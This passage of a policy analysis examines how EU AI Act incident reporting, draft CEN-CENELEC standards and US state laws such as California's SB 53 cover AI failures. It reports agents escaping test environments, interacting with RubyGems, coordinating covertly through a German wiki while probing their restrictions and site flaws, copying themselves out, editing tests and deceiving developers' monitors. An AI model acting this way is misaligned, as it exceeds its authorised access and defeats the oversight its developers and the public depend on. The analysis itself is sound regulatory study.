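Less is known about Meta's case. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen included the company when she spoke about loss-of-control incidents to the Commission's scientific panel in October. Because Meta hasn't signed the Code, it has to report only the harms listed in Article 3, and must do so "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline. Virkkunen also mentioned independent organisations that evaluate models. They are not providers, so the developer must still report any incident, though it may first have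 to learn of it from the evaluator. The Code requires signatories to tell such outsiders about any direct reporting channels.

In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI submitted no report. Soares says the Act required one, but that depends on what the models did. "Interacted" could mean anything from reading public pages to planting harmful code. The five-day deadline should have applied if they attacked the service, but if they did no harm, OpenAI could argue that the episode was at most a near miss.

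### The German wiki

The incident that fits the rules least well involved DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers. Four researchers found that, between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

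The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The episode therefore seems to fall outside Article 3, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines for security breaches or serious harm don't clearly cover it either. Safety researchers still have good reason to care about it, because thousands of agents communicated for weeks through a channel their developer had not approved, and the Code lists "colluding" with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk.

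OpenAI treated the wiki episode as misalignment and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. This classification can affect what a developer reports, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious security breaches but none for misalignment as such. Euronews (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". The company promised to publish a framework. Fortune (2026) reports that American law did not require disclosure either.

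OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson declined to say when it arrived. The date matters because, as The Next Web notes, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode weeks before the company spoke publicly. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office discovered the episode through its own monitoring. A system that relies on providers to report incidents can't work when the provider doesn't notice them, however short the deadlines are.

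### What the Commission has done

A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission evaluates models, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has said that more than 30 providers received requests. Mondaq explains that these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and that the Commission asked them about the missing summaries and about copyright, so we can learn little about safety from this figure.

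The Commission sent a separate set of questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, without naming the developers. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This suggests that the AI Office regards containment as part of a provider's existing duties, although the questions aren't a legal ruling.

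OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November it sent them further questions, including which models had behaved unexpectedly. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

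The Commission can fine a model provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to these requests, and if the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The scientific panel can also send an alert, by a simple majority vote, that allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate a model or demand measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

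By November 2026 the Commission had announced no breach of the Act and no fine over the incidents. Some caution is reasonable, because the EU's courts have never ruled on the research exclusion and losing the first case could weaken the rules for years. But the Commission doesn't need a court case to explain which escapes it expects developers to report. It published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, and could add a section for near misses and for misalignment that has caused no harm. Reporting these would be voluntary unless the EU changed the Act or signatories agreed to a stricter Code, but the new section would still make the AI Office more likely to learn about future incidents like RubyGems or DseWiki from the developer.

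### The five questions applied to containment

| Question | Models released or intended for release | Models kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Partly: the Code names loss of control and models copying themselves out, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes neither | The same |
| Must someone assess it? | Yes, as part of systemic risk, with a full assessment before release | Signatories must run lighter tests; for others it depends on how far the research exclusion reaches |
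| Must someone reduce it? | Yes, as far as systemic risk requires, though sceptics doubt that this applies before release | Signatories have committed to it; the legal duty is disputed |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Since August 2026, but for tests before release the Commission plans to act only if a model escapes and affects the EU market | Only after such an escape, if the courts accept the Commission's reading; a recall would achieve nothing |

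## Technical standards and measurable requirements

None of the EU duties examined so far has an official threshold for compliance. For high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves much of the job of setting thresholds to committees of engineers, companies and other interested groups, which write technical standards. By late 2026 most of these standards were still drafts, and under the draft on risk management, the company whose product is being tested sets the threshold.

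### From a legal phrase to a test

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an AI system that sorts CVs to have "an appropriate level" of robustness. To test for that, someone must first decide which changes in conditions the test should cover, which CVs represent those changes, how many CVs to use, what to measure and how good the result must be.

The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that settle such questions. Their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard and opens it to public comment, a stage called the *enquiry*. A formal vote normally follows, and then the standard is published.

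A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission does so if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act. Companies that follow the standard then gain the presumption of compliance. An annex in the drafts matches their clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which duties the presumption would cover. A standard on record-keeping, for example, would not help a company show that its product is robust.

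### Management-system and performance standards

A *management-system standard* requires an organisation to have a process, while a *performance standard* requires a product to meet a limit. The two invented requirements below illustrate the difference, using the CV sorter that was right about 92 per cent of ordinary CVs and 78 per cent of foreign ones.

| | Management-system standard | Performance standard |
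|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The company has a written procedure for finding changes in conditions that could affect accuracy, sets a criterion for each, records the results and reviews them yearly | On 1,000 CVs from each country where the company sells the sorter, at least 80 per cent of decisions are correct |
| What an inspector checks | The procedure, the records and who signed them | The test result |
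| Outcome for the sorter | Passes if the company recorded the 78 per cent and judged it acceptable under its own criterion | Fails |

A good performance standard has to specify the test as well as the limit. Suppose the sorter's true accuracy on foreign CVs is 78 per cent and the pass mark is 80. On a random sample of 100 CVs it would pass by luck more than one time in three, but on 1,000 it would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. If the company could take the 100-CV test three times with fresh samples and report the best result, the sorter would have about a three in four chance of passing.

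EU rules already set detailed testing requirements for some products. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed.

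### The European standards in late 2026

The committee has split the AI Act's requirements among several documents. The first to be finished was a management-system standard.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved in mid-2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent for public comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent for public comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
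| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Registered as a project on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed EN 18286 as published in July. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), recorded that the formal vote closed on 11 June and marked the standard "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act, so at that point it gave no presumption of compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date the standard took effect, but taking effect is separate from being referenced in the Official Journal.

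EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including design, testing, suppliers, changes to its systems and the reporting of serious incidents. In the draft released for comment, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. That makes sense for a compliance standard, but it means that a company needs the other documents to find out how accurate or robust its product has to be.

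Work on a robustness standard is the furthest behind. In May 2026 the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still listed a combined draft on "accuracy and robustness", ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). The committee has since given that draft's number to a document on transparency, and the project register of the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now lists robustness as a separate project. Accuracy became its own project on the same day. So the requirement that researchers can most easily express as a number had no separate draft to comment on.

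### What the drafts would require

The draft on risk management comes closest to settling who chooses the pass mark. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It sets out a process of identifying hazards, estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, testing, adding controls and judging the remaining risk. The CV sorter's maker would therefore have to justify its 90 per cent minimum, or any other figure it chose, without a benchmark in the standard.

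The same draft defines "state of the art" as what is generally accepted as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. The Code of Practice sets a higher bar, the forefront of research. A signatory could therefore have to use a new method for detecting goal misgeneralisation on its most capable models years before the maker of a hiring tool had to consider it.

The draft uses the Act's definition of "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. This could help with goal misspecification. If a tool is sold as a way to find good workers, agreement with recruiters' past decisions would not count as performance, which supports the argument against testing the tool against those decisions.

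The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), goes furthest towards testing. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15. It has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal.

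Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the draft also lets a provider use another measure and justify it in its technical documentation. This is a sensible answer to Marino's complaint that the Act requires companies to solve open problems, but it lets the company make the first judgement about what is attainable.

The draft's definitions may not cover the applicant who rewords her CV. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and a thorough rewording may not be small. Its term "model evasion" is broader and would probably cover her case if she counts as an attacker, but it is unclear whether she does. The introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties", while the definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" ones, so the draft repeats the Act's inconsistency between Article 15 and its recital.

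The draft on human oversight addresses several weaknesses of Article 14. The table of contents in the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on cases where intervening in real time is technically infeasible. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, which Article 14 doesn't require, and one on keeping reviewers independent of each other when they check matches from remote identification systems. If the final standard requires tests with planted errors, the results will show how often overseers catch errors, evidence that Article 14 doesn't call for. The standard could go further by requiring a minimum detection rate.

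### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The draft on risk management opened for public comment only three months before that date, and the draft on human oversight opened for comment in Germany after it.

Part of the delay stems from JTC 21's decision in 2024 not to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. Writing new standards takes longer than adapting existing ones. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) attributes the decision to "the specificities of the European context". The committee had a good reason, because a company that follows a general risk standard may mainly consider risks to itself, such as lawsuits, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and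 rights. The European draft states that it is not for managing risks that organisations face.

In spring 2025 the trade unions' next reports still had drafts going out for comment over the summer, though ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned readers to expect delays. That autumn CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures:

- They stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).
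- They told the committee to set up small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.
- They allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry was positive.

If a standard skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A test could therefore be published unchanged even if a researcher had correctly pointed out that it was easy to cheat. Several committee members warned that the acceleration measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The quality management standard did eventually go to a formal vote.

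CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards" in late 2025. By then the lag had prompted suggestions to delay parts of the Act, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Because the standards are optional, the EU could have let the duties apply in August 2026 and left companies to work out how to comply. Some authorities had prepared for a gap. For example, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) gave Spanish companies practical advice to use until the standards arrived. But the EU decided that a delay was better than duties nobody knew how to meet. The delay spares small companies guesswork but leaves job applicants without the duties' protection in the meantime.

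The new dates may still be too early for a robustness standard to be ready. EN 18286 took about eight months from going out for comment to the end of its vote. At the same pace, a draft robustness standard would have to go out for comment by about April 2027 to be approved by December, when the duties for CV-sorting systems begin. The Commission would still have to review it.

### International and American documents

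Companies that don't want to wait can use older documents from ISO and IEC, or from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Following these documents does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

*ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) is the main management-system standard for AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. Outside auditors can certify compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the standard as process-oriented and without procedures for verifying the Act's requirements. The "AI objectives" in the standard are the organisation's goals, such as using AI fairly, not the scores it trains its systems to optimise. A certified company could train a hiring tool on the wrong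 objective without breaking any specific rule in the standard.

*ISO/IEC 23894* gives guidance on managing AI risks. Pouget and Zuhdi found that this document and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* both require companies to document the consequences of risks and decide which risks are acceptable, but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so. Neither treats goal misspecification as a separate problem. Companies could include it in their list of risks, but little in either document would remind them to.

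The *ISO/IEC 24029* series covers the robustness of neural networks, so it deals with the product itself. It includes formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a defined range. Such a proof covers every change in the set Δ from the definition of adversarial robustness. These proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and it is difficult to define mathematically all the ways of rewording a CV without changing its facts. The series does not cover goal misspecification.

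NIST's framework is voluntary and sorts a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its 2024 *Generative AI Profile* applies these to twelve risks, including invented facts, weak information security and over-reliance on AI. Goal misspecification isn't one of the twelve, but a company might discover it by following the advice to compare a system with its intended use.

AI agents are a newer gap in the standards. Luxembourg's data sheet lists the major international AI standards, both published and in preparation, and none of their titles mentions agents. The planned guidance on human oversight and the planned series on AI testing may cover agents.

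### An early diagnosis and what has happened since

Pouget and Zuhdi identified most of these difficulties in March 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act. They called AI standards incomplete and immature compared with those in similar industries, and cited a study in which the Joint Research Centre rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor in maturity and detail.

Pouget and Zuhdi gave a partly technical explanation for why so many AI standards dealt with governance, transparency and human control but remained vague about technical requirements. Engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, because people designed each piece to do something specific. Machine-learning systems have no such parts, so developers have to rely on tests, which are a poor guide to how a system will behave in new situations. The software safety standard IEC 61508 recommends against AI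 in safety-critical systems for this reason.

The other part was political, because members of CEN and CENELEC felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to decide how much interference with fundamental rights was acceptable. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the Commission set the thresholds itself. For example, it could require further investigation when a job evaluation system's scores consistently differ by 20 per cent between protected groups, and set a lower threshold for access to medical care.

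Pouget and Zuhdi's diagnosis about thresholds still holds. The 2026 risk management draft includes an annex on fundamental rights, but providers still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. International work on the functional safety of AI, which was newly announced when they wrote, was still in development in July 2026.

There has been more progress in tying requirements to the seriousness of the risk. Pouget and Zuhdi criticised a transparency standard for describing five measurable levels without explaining which risks called for which level. The draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), does tie its requirement to the risk. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An inspector can check this without debating what "appropriate" means. However, this limit applies only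 to record-keeping, and a limit on errors is much harder to specify.

### Linking duties to checks

While the committees worked, researchers tried to connect the Act's duties to things an inspector could verify. Buscemi and colleagues sorted the duties for high-risk systems into eleven requirements, broke these into smaller parts and matched each part with ways to check it. They drew on ISO standards, an auditing manual, the Code of Practice and, where those were not specific enough, scientific papers. They divided the methods into *controls*, which check processes and safeguards, and *tests*, which measure how a system behaves.

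All seven methods listed for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system. For robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data and attempts by testers to break the system. This difference matches the state of the research fairly well. It also fits *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which concludes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle duties like those in Article 14.

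But several of the tests only check that somebody ran a test. For example, an inspector examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted". The CV sorter would pass, since its maker tested it on reworded CVs, even though it got only 41 per cent right. The mapping is useful for finding out whether a company has forgotten something, but it doesn't help an inspector decide whether a result is good enough. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that it is prescriptive or complete.

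Most European standards in preparation are for high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, detailed requirements have to come from interpreting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the study, signatories must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The study interprets the commitment's wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

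Commitment 8 is a management-system requirement, so it is well suited to a checklist. An official can check whether a company has appointed someone to provide assurance and whether that person has access to computing power. These checks provide little evidence of whether a coding agent alters its tests. If someone discovers that it does, though, the arrangements may affect the company's response, because a person with the authority and resources to investigate can delay a release.

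### Pass marks or process

The main argument against fixed pass marks is that researchers know too little to choose good ones. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that one model can fall above or below a limit depending on how testers score cheating. A limit can also go out of date before a committee has finished voting on it. AI includes too many techniques and uses for one number to suit them all, and a pass mark of 80 per cent might be higher than a film recommender needs but dangerously low for a tumour detector. Pouget and Zuhdi report that some standards organisations even suggested that the EU shouldn't use its product safety framework for AI if it insisted on both subjective tests and a high level of legal certainty.

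A pass mark also changes how companies behave. Once a score of 80 per cent gives a presumption of compliance, a company has less reason to aim for 90. It may also tune its product to the official test, which is similar to reward hacking in a model.

Process rules can create a different problem by rewarding companies that set themselves low minimums. Suppose two companies sell the same sorter, which gets 78 per cent of foreign CVs right. One has set its minimum at 85 per cent and the other at 75. The first fails its own test and has to improve or withdraw the product, while the second files a report and carries on selling. The European draft limits this somewhat by requiring objective criteria and giving guidance in an annex on the evidence behind them. An authority could ask the second company why it chose 75. But if the company had a plausible answer and the standard gave it a presumption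 of compliance, the authority would have to show that the answer was wrong, without an official minimum to cite.

Defenders of process rules can reply that a company that must write down a criterion before testing would find it harder to change it afterwards. The records of many companies would also show what results are achievable, which regulators would need to know to set a sensible limit later. The records would only help with this if companies ran comparable tests. If one company tests its CV sorter on 100 CVs from Austria and another uses 1,000 from Japan, their percentages can't be compared.

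Regulators would therefore do better to standardise robustness tests before setting pass marks. A standard could specify the minimum sample size, the kinds of rewording testers must try and the figures providers must publish, and leave the pass mark open for a few years. Employers could then compare products, and an authority could ask why one company's sorter does much worse than its competitors'. Pass marks could come first for narrow uses with serious consequences, as they did for medical tests. China's pass marks for generative AI suggest that setting them is possible in practice, whether or not the numbers it chose are good ones.

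This approach would also suit human oversight, because providers can plant errors and report how many the overseers catch, even if no one has agreed what rate is sufficient. It would help much less with goal misgeneralisation, because researchers have not yet invented a test for the committees to standardise. Until they do, the most a standard can do is probably to require companies to look for the problem and record what they tried.

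## American laws on developers' safety frameworks

American states let the developers of the most powerful models write the whole safety plan, while the European draft on risk management lets a company choose the pass mark for its own product. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, report certain incidents to the state, and make no false statements about its risks. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules.

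California adopted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions almost word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models, whereas SB 53 relies on written policies and reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

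### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

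*California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a model and to report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must write a safety framework. In AGORA's text of the law, the civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could face it. The EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is at least 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

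### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A framework has to deal only with *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
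- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts loss of control into a binding law, whereas the EU mentions it in a recital and a voluntary code. The item covers loss of control from any cause, including goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

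Many other failures don't fit the definition, however much harm they do. Suppose a model that runs part of a power grid fails in unusual weather and 60 people die. This robustness failure passes the threshold for deaths, but the risk wouldn't be catastrophic under SB 53 because the model didn't attack anything, evade anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon. A signatory of the EU's Code would probably have to consider this risk.

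### Which failures developers must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

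Deception is the only category of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. This makes it the most useful category for safety research, because the state could learn of misaligned behaviour early.

SB 53 would probably require a developer to report a coding agent that secretly edited the tests for its next model so that a dangerous model passed, because the agent would have deceived the company and weakened the company's controls. The developer would not have to report an agent that hid wrong totals in a customer's billing program, even though both cases are reward hacking.

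The law makes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skills is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exception arguably doesn't apply if the model hides its actions from the developer's monitors during such a test. The developer would still be first to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

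SB 53 probably didn't require developers to report most of the break-ins and escapes of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend mainly on whether its agents had deceived the company to get past its controls. A model that copied itself to a rented server without deceiving its developer would fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The EU's Code expressly sets a five-day deadline for reporting that kind of escape.

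Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year from 2027. Other developers may therefore learn little about an incident that could also happen to them.

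### Duties before a model's release

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

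Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties avoid the EU's dispute about unreleased models because the framework must cover internal use, however long before release it begins. But a model's escape before release would violate SB 53 only if the developer had departed from its framework or failed to report an incident that met the law's definition.

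The framework's thresholds are for capabilities, as in the Code's compulsory risk tiers. A developer could set thresholds for biological knowledge and hacking skill but none for how often its agents exceed their authorised scope. The main exception is circumvention of oversight, a behaviour that the framework has to address.

The table shows how far SB 53 deals with each technical problem. The New York and Illinois laws give nearly the same answers.

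| Problem | Must the framework address it? | Can it trigger an incident report? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | Not as such | Only if it leads to one of the four kinds of incident |
| Reward hacking | Only where it could lead to catastrophe, for example by getting round oversight | Yes, if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Not as such | Only if it leads to one of the four kinds of incident |
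| Misalignment | Partly, through evading control and circumventing oversight | Yes, through deception or through loss of control that injures someone |
| Robustness to changed conditions | No | Hardly ever |
| Robustness to attack | Partly, through safeguards and the security of weights | Yes, if tampering with weights injures someone |
| Human oversight | The risk that a model gets round it, but not whether overseers catch errors | Only if a model gets round it by deception or causes injury |
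| Scalable oversight | No | No |
| Validity of safety tests | Only through the use of outside assessors | No |

The ban on false statements offers some protection against bad tests. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and it must not mislead readers about catastrophic risk. But the ban doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could face a penalty for hiding a bad result but probably not for honestly reporting a poor test.

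### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act "closely tracks" SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

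| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a framework | From January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

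The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, which gives the state a better argument against vague promises. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and add reporting requirements. New York can therefore improve its disclosure rules without a new law, for example by requiring developers to publish more information after an incident.

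New York dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Whistleblowers matter for these laws because a state official can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going further than California. In both states, the specific whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who notices a badly designed reward may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

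The main new element in Illinois's law is an annual audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

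Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That is partly right. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. An audit would expose a company that promised not to use an agent that alters more than 1 per cent of its tests and then ignored that limit. But if the framework lets staff use an agent that alters 20 per cent of its tests, the auditor could still find full compliance.

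### California's registers of outside assessors

California's approach to independent checks on AI is voluntary. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on such checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. A press release on the California State Senate website describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework" under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

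These laws could make it easier to find a competent assessor, but they don't require a frontier developer to hire one. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards" in addition to minimum ones. Assessors could then have compared a developer's model with public standards rather than only with the developer's own plan.

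In July 2026 Illinois was the only state whose AI law required an audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia had told officials to study the use of independent verification organisations. A discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", from one legislator in each party, would have the government license such organisations and require large frontier developers to use them.

### The White House accord and federal law

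On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

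On paper, the accord deals with misalignment more directly than the state laws do. The companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which covers the break-ins of 2026 whether or not anyone was hurt or deceived. The accord binds Meta, at least morally, to a promise about alignment, although Meta refused to sign the EU's Code.

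The accord has no penalties, appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both claim to monitor alignment even if one runs thousands of tests and the other reads a few transcripts. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could eventually make their claims comparable. According to the accord, it may also make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

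In June, Trump ordered a voluntary federal process for vetting advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework behind the process. Without its text, outsiders can't tell whether the government tests for misaligned behaviour or only for dangerous abilities.

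Federal legislation could override a state statute, but a voluntary accord cannot. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so one agency's contract could weaken the state's rules for a particular company. All three states allow developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal rule that state officials have approved. Illinois accepts only federal rules that include audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

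The next federal proposals may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Whether a company's own plan can cover a problem

The state laws enforce promises that developers choose for themselves. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures it requires. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but it decides how much risk to accept.

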